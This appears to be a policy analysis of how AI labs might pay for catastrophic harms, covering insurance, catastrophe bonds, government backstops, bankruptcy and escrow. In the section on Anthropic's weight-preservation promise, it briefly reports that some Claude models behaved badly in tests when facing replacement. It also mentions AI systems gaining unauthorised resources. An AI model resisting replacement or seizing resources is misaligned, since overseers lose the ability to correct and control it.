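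The best reason to think that rivals could pay is the wealth of the large technology companies. In 2025, Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, and all four have profitable businesses besides selling AI models. However, Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic. If Anthropic caused the accident, their stakes would lose value just as Google was billed for the damage. Amazon would also be billed if the scheme covered it.

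Friedman's formula could make the problem worse, because it charges companies according to their computing power and AI revenue, so those that depend most on AI get large bills. Charging them according to their other assets would make payment more secure, but would give a risky lab less reason to become safer.

The industry as a whole can also be judgment-proof. Weil estimates that joint liability, which lets victims pursue several responsible parties for the same harm, would raise the largest payable sum by less than a factor of ten. Ten times Anthropic's cash is about $1.3 trillion, a twelfth of the pandemic's estimated cost to the United States. If labs expected a disaster as costly as the pandemic to bankrupt them all, sharing the liability would give them little extra reason to police one another. Annual instalments like the nuclear industry's might keep more labs solvent, but only if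 they still had an AI business to pay from.

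## Insurance, captive insurers and catastrophe bonds

A lab's own assets may be worth little after a serious accident. An insurer with plenty of other business could still pay if the lab went bankrupt, but only if the policy covers enough of the losses and the insurer survives the accident too.

### What cover the labs have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. According to a Reuters summary by Dey (2025), one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was significantly lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said the insurance industry lacked enough capacity for AI model providers, meaning that insurers would not put enough capital at risk. Besides setting investors' money aside,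 OpenAI had discussed creating a captive insurer, an insurance company that a firm owns and funds to insure itself.

Almost a year later, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, still gave $300 million as OpenAI's reported limit. It contrasts this with property and marine cargo insurance, where a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover.

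Anthropic warned investors about the shortage in its October 2026 prospectus. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast.

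But Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear someone else's losses however large they are. Insurance policies have caps, so the larger such a loss, the greater the share Anthropic would have to pay itself.

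Even a $300 million policy is small compared with the labs' own money. In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster, it would raise the amount available to victims from $130 billion to $130.3 billion.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

A business liability policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an accident involving AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and many now want the option of removing it. Verisk's ISO unit writes standard policy language for American insurers, and in 2025 it introduced forms that exclude generative AI. The form for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026.

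The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording, which would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could then lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG filed for one but has said it has no current plans to apply it.

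These forms mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they also matter to people injured by a lab's model. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system might sue both the hospital and the lab. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous 12 months' fees, so if OpenAI were the lab, the hospital could recover little from it. If the hospital's insurer had excluded AI and the hospital couldn't pay, the patient would depend on the lab alone for compensation.

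The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate policy. It found cover available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. This count overstates the gap, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. For example, injuries and physical damage from defective AI generally remain insurable.

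Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that fears about AI's insurability are exaggerated. They expect dedicated AI cover to develop like cyber insurance, which grew from a tiny market into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. In an early sign of this, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. But the specialist policies that CSIS surveyed pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which may be enough to cover losses from a faulty chatbot but not from a catastrophe.

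### How a policy can fail in a catastrophe

Insurance can become less useful as a disaster gets bigger, even if the insurer pays everything it owes. The simplest way this happens is that the harm exceeds the policy's limit. A $300 million policy covers all of a $300 million loss, 3% of a $10 billion loss and 0.06% of a $500 billion loss.

Exclusions can reduce the payment to nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. If an AI policy had the same terms, and a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it to shut down a power grid, both exclusions could apply. Theft by a state is one of the main dangers that labs' safety frameworks discuss. An insurer may also refuse to pay if the policyholder was reckless or grossly negligent. Such a clause gives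 a lab a reason to be careful, but if the lab is reckless anyway, its victims can't be compensated with the insurer's money.

Insurers can also dispute who caused the harm. Fasken's *Insurers Could Pull Back from AI Coverage* (2025) notes that responsibility may be spread across developers, model providers, integrators and users. Each company's insurer can argue that another insurer should pay. An insurer might settle a small claim to save legal fees, but it has good reason to spend years contesting one for $300 million.

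A bigger threat to insurers is that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $10 million, and each policyholder has a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $1 billion, and will very rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. Average claims are still $1 billion a year, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $100 billion.

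Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Conventional software has already failed in this way. Trout estimates that the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which hit many unrelated businesses at once, cost tens of billions of dollars worldwide.

Insurers pass some of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, but after a failure on that scale many insurers would claim on their reinsurers at once. The state funds that pay a failed insurer's claims rely on contributions from the surviving insurers, so these funds would also struggle if several insurers failed together.

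The bond insurers of 2007 promised far more than they could pay in a crash. Low limits and exclusions help AI insurers avoid the same problem. These insurers mostly promise sums they can afford, which makes payment more reliable but leaves nearly all of a catastrophe uninsured.

### Outside insurers, captives and mutuals

A lab that can't buy enough cover from an outside insurer could fund a captive or join other labs in forming a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The following invented example compares the three kinds of insurer. A lab has caused a disaster and owes its victims $5 billion, which its insurer has promised to cover.

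The captive holds $1 billion in safe assets and relies on the lab for the other $4 billion. The mutual also holds $1 billion and can call on each of its five member labs for another $800 million. The outside insurer can draw on the capital behind its whole business.

| Situation after the disaster | Outside insurer pays | Captive pays | Mutual pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the responsible lab is bankrupt | $5bn | $1bn | $4.2bn |
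| All five labs are bankrupt | $5bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| All five labs are bankrupt and thousands of other businesses claim too | Perhaps much less than $5bn | $1bn | $1bn |

The captive has specific wrong-way risk because it depends on the company it insures. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" rather than a form of cover. The captive still has some value because the lab has to put money aside before an accident, and the captive can use part of that money to buy reinsurance. But if the captive lent its $1 billion back to the lab, or invested it in the lab's shares, even that money could be lost.

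Captives work better when a loss leaves the parent company healthy. Google and Microsoft already use them, and *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes their growing use to cover physical risks at data centres. A company with many data centres can afford to rebuild one after a fire, but it may not be able to pay for a disaster that also turns its customers and investors against it.

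A mutual spreads the loss among several labs, which helps if the others are still solvent. But it has the same general wrong-way risk as shared liability among rival labs, since one disaster could hurt them all. It could reduce this risk by collecting more money in advance, or by buying reinsurance from companies with little exposure to AI.

Trout favours a mutual mainly because it might prevent accidents. No single lab would control its board, and every member would lose money if another was careless. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) similarly proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The nuclear industry has such a mutual and a joint pool run by insurers. Trout suggests that if labs wouldn't form a mutual voluntarily, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory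 and require insurers to supply it through a joint company.

The outside insurer pays most in the example, but no insurer is known to offer a lab $5 billion of cover for AI accidents. For now, a lab that wants that much protection would need to use a captive or a mutual, or raise money from investors outside the insurance industry.

### How a catastrophe bond would pay

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Reti and Weil propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that frontier labs issue them too.

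Suppose a lab wants $100 million of protection for three years. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists only for the bond. Investors buy the bond for $100 million, which the vehicle holds as collateral in safe assets it can sell quickly. Every year the lab pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no event in the three years meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, known as the trigger, the investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

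A catastrophe bond removes much of the wrong-way risk because the money is raised before any accident. The nuclear industry's second layer of cover, by contrast, consists of payments that reactor owners promise to make after an accident. A bond still depends on the lab to keep paying the coupon. A lab short of cash might stop paying, or not replace an expiring bond, just as it was cutting its spending on safety.

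Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They expect investors to want that 2% plus four to six times as much again, because nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe:

Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five labs each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The paper calls this a floor and suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence.

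The bonds would be expensive. On these figures, the labs would pay $50 million a year to transfer expected losses of $7 million to $10 million. Natural catastrophe bonds have also cost more than their expected losses, historically about two to five times as much. But a lab has less reason than most buyers to pay such a price, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. A law could require labs to buy the bonds, as the paper suggests.

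The amounts are also small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Even $5 billion would cover only half the cost of an attack like NotPetya and 1% of a $500 billion disaster.

### Triggers and collateral

A catastrophe bond could pay out once a court awards damages against the lab. This trigger is accurate, but victims could wait years for the money. A parametric trigger depends on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. The payment would be quick, but it is hard to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A model could cause great harm without meeting the trigger, or meet it without hurting anyone. The evidence might also be in the lab's own logs, which it would have to preserve and hand over during a crisis.

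A third type of trigger depends on total AI losses across the industry. It avoids arguments about which lab was responsible, but a careful lab's bond would pay out because of a careless rival, which would weaken each lab's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court would release it after finding the lab liable. Escrow would protect the money during the case, but victims would still have to wait.

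A disaster that triggered the bond would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose money on the bond while losing money elsewhere. Reti and Weil accept that this might deter some investors, and suggest that they could offset the risk by betting against technology shares. The correlation makes the bond more expensive for the lab, but it doesn't threaten victims' compensation as long as the vehicle holds safe assets.

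Government bonds would probably keep their value after a large cyberattack on one industry, but a disaster that shut down the payment system or led to a war could make them hard to sell. Money also buys less if hospitals and power stations have stopped working. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that, in the extreme case, there would be nobody left to sue. A catastrophe bond that has paid for one disaster also has less money for the next, and investors might refuse to buy another.

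### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Trout recounts that insurers bore $32.5 billion of losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001, then limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Although existing policies had paid out, new ones became hard to find. Banks often required such cover before they would lend, so large construction projects stalled.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain how the Act divides the cost of attacks between insurers and the federal government. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays claims up to a deductible based on its premiums, and if the damage is severe enough, the government pays most of the rest. For example, if an insurer had a $1 billion deductible and the government paid 80% of losses above it, a $10 billion loss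 would cost the insurer $2.8 billion and the government $7.2 billion. When total insured losses stay below a threshold in the law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later insurance premiums.

A government can borrow and tax after a disaster, so it doesn't need to hold all the money in advance. This makes its promise to pay more reliable than a lab's or an insurer's in most scenarios. But an AI catastrophe might also damage the state's finances, and officials would be deciding how much help to give while dealing with the emergency. A backstop written into law beforehand would leave them less to decide.

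The terrorism programme also includes a yearly exercise in which insurers estimate the losses from a hypothetical attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues, who want a similar exercise for AI, note that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. They acknowledge that an AI disaster could spread much further than a terrorist attack and set off other disasters, which would make the estimates less reliable.

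Governments have tended to create backstops only after insurers have withdrawn. Britain set up Pool Re, its terrorism reinsurer, in 1993 after bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market. Cyber insurers have asked for federal support but have received no clear commitment, partly because, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, nobody has settled which risks it would cover or what insurers would owe in return. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI now. An early backstop could protect the victims of the first catastrophe as well as later ones, but labs and insurers that expect a public rescue may take more risks. The deductible and surcharges in the US terrorism insurance programme limit this risk-taking by leaving insurers with part of the loss.

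### Whether insurers would make labs safer

Insurance can encourage carelessness because the insurer pays part of the cost of an accident, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its customers, charging risky ones more and refusing those that don't meet its standards. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

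The potential for such an effect is greatest where companies would otherwise take too little care. Trout argues that this is true of frontier AI because labs are racing for customers, rivals benefit from one another's safety research, and founders tend to be overconfident. But the insurer also needs enough expertise, independence and money at stake to act. Trout therefore recommends compulsory cover for a few major developers, limited to catastrophes and supplied by one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual. The rules would bar pure captives, which lack the independence to restrain their owners.

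Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would do much, based mainly on the record of cyber insurance. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies for using them. Instead, insurers mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue and industry, and relied on questionnaires to assess its security. A customer could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, while leaving some old accounts without it. Insurers also had poor data, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them.

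Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because the technology changes quickly and even its developers don't agree on how to make it safe. They want governments to directly require testing, audits and incident reports.

Trout replies that cyber insurers' record has since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on a few controls that every customer must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that even crude premiums can restrain a lab if they rise as it deploys its models more widely.

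Nuclear insurers provide Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster. By the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 by the government's. The insurers were much closer. But they were judging a small number of similar machines, whereas a lab may release several new models in a year. Trout also has an interest in the outcome, having joined an AI insurance start-up after completing the research.

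Cyber insurers compete for thousands of ordinary businesses, so their record is weak evidence against having a single specialist insurer cover a handful of labs. It is better evidence of what to expect if governments leave the market alone, and Trout agrees that the market would need government help.

The size of the policy matters as much as the insurer's expertise. In the earlier example, $3 billion of safeguards would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. For an insurer with a $300 million limit, those safeguards would reduce the expected payout by only $3 million, so it would have little reason to insist on them. If it did insist, a lab with more than $100 billion in cash could go without the policy. The insurer might still demand cheap precautions the lab had neglected, such as better access controls.

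A catastrophe bond has a similar weakness. Reti and Weil want part of each lab's coupon to depend on an independent index of the lab's safety. If a safe lab paid 10% and a risky one 14%, becoming safer would save the risky lab $4 million a year on $100 million of cover. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about half an hour.

Compulsory cover with a high limit would change these incentives, since the lab couldn't go without it and the insurer would have much more to lose. Weil argues that insurers' risk assessments would then also be more trustworthy than those of auditors whom the labs choose, because an insurer that misjudged a lab would lose its own capital. However, Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work unless the law also makes labs liable for the harm. An insurer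 that expects courts not to hold a lab liable has little reason to make it safer.

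## What insolvency does to a lab's promises

A lab that owes more than its cash and insurance can cover may end up in bankruptcy court. The court would oversee who gets paid and who takes over the lab's models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to that point, but both plan spending they can afford only if they grow rapidly.

### How exposed the labs are

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found $122 billion of cash and short-term investments in the October prospectus. That is slightly less than Mowshowitz's $131 billion, perhaps because the two writers counted investments differently. The IPO then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic therefore probably has around $200 billion in cash and short-term investments.

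Anthropic's computing commitments now exceed Mowshowitz's October estimate of roughly $800 billion. They stood at $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of 2 November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later they stood at $900.9 billion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) breaks down. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year after the first year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

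The table assumes that Anthropic starts with $200 billion, spends all its revenue on these commitments and spreads the payments evenly within each period.

| Revenue after September 2026 | Shortfall by the end of 2030 | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68bn a year | $163bn | After 2030 |
| Halves to $34bn a year | $307bn | Autumn 2029 |
| Stops completely | $452bn | Late 2028 |

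Wages and other costs would bring those dates forward, while new investment or easier terms from suppliers would push them back. Anthropic can also cancel some of its contracts, though Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion itemised in the first prospectus is non-cancellable. According to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers, but only as they deliver the capacity.

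A disappointing year would therefore not bankrupt Anthropic. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, under 0.3% of its probable cash, and included $2 billion of non-cash charges. Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. But most of its computing bills are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

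OpenAI depends more on investors. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Its operating loss last quarter was about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. In July OpenAI projected that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and burn $278 billion of cash, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That projection already assumed annual revenue would grow roughly tenfold, to $350 billion.

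OpenAI can still raise large sums. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described one such deal in November. But Dina reports that OpenAI has given investors more time to join a $20 billion round, which would cover less than half of this year's cash burn. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, so it pays a lot to borrow.

Insolvency is unlikely at either company while demand grows and investors keep lending or buying shares. It becomes plausible if both stop at once, which a severe accident could cause. Customers might leave and regulators might halt a lab's products just as victims claimed damages and investors withdrew. About 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus cover risks to its business, including models that take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes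 90 pages to risk* (2026). If an accident at another lab frightened investors away from the whole industry, it would hurt OpenAI sooner than Anthropic, which has already collected its money.

Even then, a lab might not go bankrupt. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they might prefer to renegotiate its bills. A struggling lab might also sell itself to a richer company before it ran out of cash.

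### From filing to sale

A large American company usually files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets its managers keep running it while they restructure its debts or sell it. Under Chapter 7, a trustee replaces the managers and sells what the company owns. The table shows what typically happens to a damages claim, an outside evaluator's contract, a safety team and the model weights.

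| Stage | Damages claim | Evaluator's contract | Safety team | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The lawsuit stops, and the victim files a claim in the bankruptcy | Continues for now | Stays if managers keep paying it | The lab keeps them, under court supervision |
| Ranking of debts | Behind secured lenders and the costs of the case | Old unpaid fees rank with victims' claims | Recent unpaid wages have priority, up to a cap | A lender that took them as security has first claim on their value |
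| Review of contracts | Suppliers with cancelled contracts compete for the same money | The lab can reject it | Managers can cut it | The lab must keep paying someone to store and guard them |
| Sale | Victims share the price with other creditors | The buyer chooses whether to take it on | The buyer chooses whom to hire | The buyer controls them |

The automatic stay, which takes effect as soon as a company files for bankruptcy, halts private lawsuits and prevents any creditor from seizing assets ahead of the others. It has an exception for public safety, so a regulator could still ask a court to stop a dangerous practice, but it would have to wait with the other creditors to collect a fine.

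Secured lenders can claim the value of specific assets that the company pledged to them. Accident victims are usually unsecured creditors, who have no such claim. In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster, victims received all of the responsible lab's $130 billion. Suppose instead that secured lenders take $20 billion and the bankruptcy costs $5 billion, leaving $105 billion for unsecured creditors. The lab also abandons its computing contracts, and its suppliers claim $200 billion. Unsecured claims now total $700 billion, so each unsecured creditor gets 15 cents on the dollar and the victims get $75 billion.

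Suppliers would have to try to rent the computers to someone else, and any rent they received would reduce their claims. Finding new customers would be harder if the accident had reduced demand for AI everywhere, so the victims' share would be smallest in an industry-wide crisis. Punitive damages, such as those Weil proposes for near misses, would be even less likely to be paid, because in a liquidation they rank behind ordinary unsecured claims.

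A bankrupt company can reject a contract if both sides still have substantial duties under it. The law treats rejection as a breach, so an evaluator whose testing contract was rejected could claim its lost fees as an unsecured creditor. It might collect 15% of them, but it couldn't insist on continuing to test the models. The public would lose the benefit of the testing and have no claim.

Creditors have some reason to keep the lab's security staff, because the weights would lose much of their value if a thief published them. This is a right-way effect, since a lab that depends on selling its models has more reason to guard them. But creditors would gain little from paying a team to study whether the next model might deceive people, especially if the lab won't build another one.

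The bankruptcy court can usually let a buyer take the assets free of earlier claims, so victims would have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds. But in 2016 a federal appeals court allowed some owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches to pursue the company that had bought the business, because the old company knew about the defect but had not given them proper notice of the sale. A lab that hid an accident before filing for bankruptcy could expose its buyer to claims in the same way.

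If creditors reorganise the lab instead of selling it, the safety promises could still lose the body that protects them. A reorganisation plan can cancel old shares when creditors aren't paid in full, and the cancelled shares could include the Class T share that gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust its power.

### 23andMe and its customers' data

No frontier lab has gone through this process, but the DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 while holding the genetic data of about 13 million people. The *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri traces much of the company's trouble to a 2023 breach in which hackers reached the data of about 7 million customers. The legal claims that followed were perhaps the biggest strain on its finances, so the failure to protect those customers' data helped cause the bankruptcy that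 put all customers' data up for sale.

23andMe had told customers that they were in control of their genetic information. Until December 2022 it also told Californians, in a notice in bold type, that it did not sell personal information. But since 2007 its main privacy statement had warned that a buyer of the business might acquire the data, and that the statement would then apply to the buyer.

Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal data can't sell the data in breach of that policy unless a court approves, after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman. Judge Brian Walsh ruled that the rule applies to the policy in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy. He acknowledged a legal scholar's warning that this was an "invitation for mischief", because a company could loosen its policy just before filing, but he thought the danger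 was limited because state privacy laws would still apply.

CFO Dive reported that the chairman of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, wrote to the official overseeing the case that "these types of promises to consumers must be kept". More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. The ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, recommended that 23andMe obtain each customer's express consent before transferring their data. Most of the states settled or dropped their opposition, but MedTech Dive reported that California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still argued that a sale without such consent would violate their genetic privacy laws.

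23andMe had already made compliance with its privacy policy a condition of bidding, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. The drug company Regeneron won an auction in May with a bid of $256 million, ahead of $146 million from TTAM, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the business. TTAM then won a final round in June with an offer of $305 million.

TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data or leave research permanently. It also agreed not to share personal information with insurers, to set up an independent privacy board within 90 days of closing, and to accept limits on future sales of the business. All employees would receive job offers, and the same small group of people would have access to the data.

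Judge Walsh approved the sale without requiring everyone's consent. According to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025), he wrote that the deal involved a sale of data "only in a technical sense" because the data would move to a new subsidiary that TTAM would then buy. But he rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive privacy policy exempted it from state law.

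The privacy promises held up well in this bankruptcy, and TTAM strengthened them in some respects. This counts against assuming that insolvency wipes out every promise that isn't about money. However, the buyer that offered these protections also paid the most, so the court never had to choose between privacy and an extra $50 million for creditors. Many of those creditors were victims of the breach, and apart from some insurance, the sale was their only obvious source of compensation. Victims of an AI accident could face the same conflict if their compensation depended on a high price for the model that harmed them.

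Public attention probably helped as well. In 2024 another genetic testing company, Invitae, sold genetic data in bankruptcy, and nobody objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman. 23andMe's customers could also protect themselves by deleting their accounts, and about 1.9 million did so after the filing. People whom a dangerous model might harm have no similar option.

### Why a buyer could ignore a safety framework

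A company that buys a lab's weights generally takes on only the duties it agrees to or that the law imposes. The public usually has no contract that would let it enforce a voluntary safety framework. Bankruptcy law has a rule protecting privacy policies, but it has no similar rule for safety frameworks and no ombudsman for AI safety. If the buyer acquired the whole company instead of its assets, the framework would remain in place, but the new owner could revise it.

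A restriction built into an asset may survive bankruptcy and bind a buyer even when a general statement of good intentions does not. Walsh noted in his opinion that bankruptcy doesn't exempt a seller from laws restricting the transfer of firearms, human organs or endangered species. A law against selling dangerous weights to a company with weak security should therefore survive too. He also cited a 1924 Supreme Court case that required a bankrupt trader's trustee to follow a commodity exchange's rules when selling the trader's seat.

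SB 53 would bind some buyers, but a company that only bought the weights might fall outside the law, at least until it started training its own frontier model. Foreign buyers could face a national security review, and competition authorities might try to block a sale to the strongest rival. Neither process would automatically preserve the seller's safeguards.

Regulators might also have little time. The 23andMe court approved a sale about three months after the company filed for bankruptcy. An AI model can become outdated much faster than a DNA database, so creditors would want to sell it quickly. Every restriction on the model's use could lower the bids, but a lender or court could still prefer a careful buyer that was more likely to complete the purchase.

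### A promise that ends with the company

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly for safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also cited users who valued particular models, research on older systems, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

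The promise avoids wrong-way risk in an unusual way, by ending when the company ceases to exist. Failing to preserve the weights after that would not break it. Like the commitment of the lab that lowered its compensation cap, this one looks reliable because it excludes the worst case, when it would matter most that someone else preserve the models.

The wording is less clear about a company that is bankrupt but still exists. If Anthropic reorganised and carried on, the promise would continue. If it sold its assets, it might survive for months as a legal shell, and a buyer that wanted exclusive control might demand that it delete its own copies of the models. Anthropic would then have to persuade the buyer to preserve the old models or explain to creditors why it should accept a lower price to keep a copy.

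Storing the weights of a two-terabyte model would cost roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices, but guarding them against skilled thieves would cost far more. An insolvent company could easily pay for storage and neglect security. Destroying a dangerous model's weights might then be safer than preserving them badly, but creditors would probably resist destroying something they could sell. Anthropic could avoid some of these problems by arranging in advance for a secure custodian to take over the weights.

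### Whether a failing lab stops racing

Insolvency might also remove some of the danger that a lab's promises address. A lab that can't pay for computers can't train a larger model, so running out of money has the same effect as keeping a pledge to pause. Its other safety promises may also require less work, since a lab with fewer users and no new models has less to test and monitor. Counting every abandoned commitment as a loss would therefore overstate the wrong-way risk.

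The argument is stronger for a lab that has already stopped than for one still trying to avoid failure. Suppose a lab has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $150 billion. If it closes in an orderly way, its shareholders get nothing. If it rushes out a risky model that has a 20% chance of raising its value to $300 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless, the shareholders get $30 billion on average. The lab's expected value falls from $100 billion to $60 billion, but its creditors bear that loss. Managers worried about legal liability or their reputations might refuse the gamble, and lenders might stop it, but the shareholders have an incentive to take more risk.

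Filing for bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end the race either. Chapter 11 exists partly to keep viable businesses running, and lenders who finance a business during bankruptcy can get priority over its older creditors. A lab with popular products could keep selling them and might resume training. If it failed completely, rivals could hire its researchers, buy its weights and rent the computers it no longer needed.

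The danger falls most if investors abandon the whole industry, because no rival would then have the money to use what the failed lab left behind. Victims' claims would be worth least in that same crash, when suppliers couldn't rent out their computers and nobody would pay much for a model. If only one lab failed, its creditors might recover far more, but only by selling its models to companies that were still racing.

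## Escrow, trust funds, bonds and pledges of shares

A lab could protect some of its promises from bankruptcy by putting money aside while it is still rich. How well this works depends on who holds the money, what they invest it in and whether the lab's creditors can reach it.

### Ways to reserve money

| Method | Who holds the money | Investments | Can the lab's creditors take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
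| Budget line | The lab, with no separate fund | None | Yes |
| Company account | The lab | Whatever the lab chooses | Usually |
| Escrow | A neutral agent, until agreed conditions occur | Usually cash or short-term government debt | Usually not, except for any part due back to the lab |
| Independent trust | A trustee | Whatever the trust's terms allow | Usually not, if the lab can't revoke the trust |
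| Surety bond | A surety company, which pays from its own assets | The surety's whole portfolio | No |
| Letter of credit | A bank, which pays from its own assets | The bank's whole balance sheet | Usually not |

Managers can spend money set aside in a budget on something else. A labelled company account is easier to audit, but the money in it still belongs to the lab. Escrow and trusts put the money under someone else's control, but a lab has to fund them early, because an American bankruptcy court can often reverse payments a company made towards existing debts in the 90 days before it filed.

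A surety bond doesn't require anyone to set aside the full sum. The lab pays a surety company to guarantee its duty, and the surety must pay if the lab doesn't perform. In coal mining, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a regulator can let the surety do the reclamation work instead of paying. A surety for an AI lab might hire a security firm to guard a bankrupt lab's weights. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay when the beneficiary asks. Both the surety and the bank would then try to recover the money from the lab, so they may demand collateral in advance.

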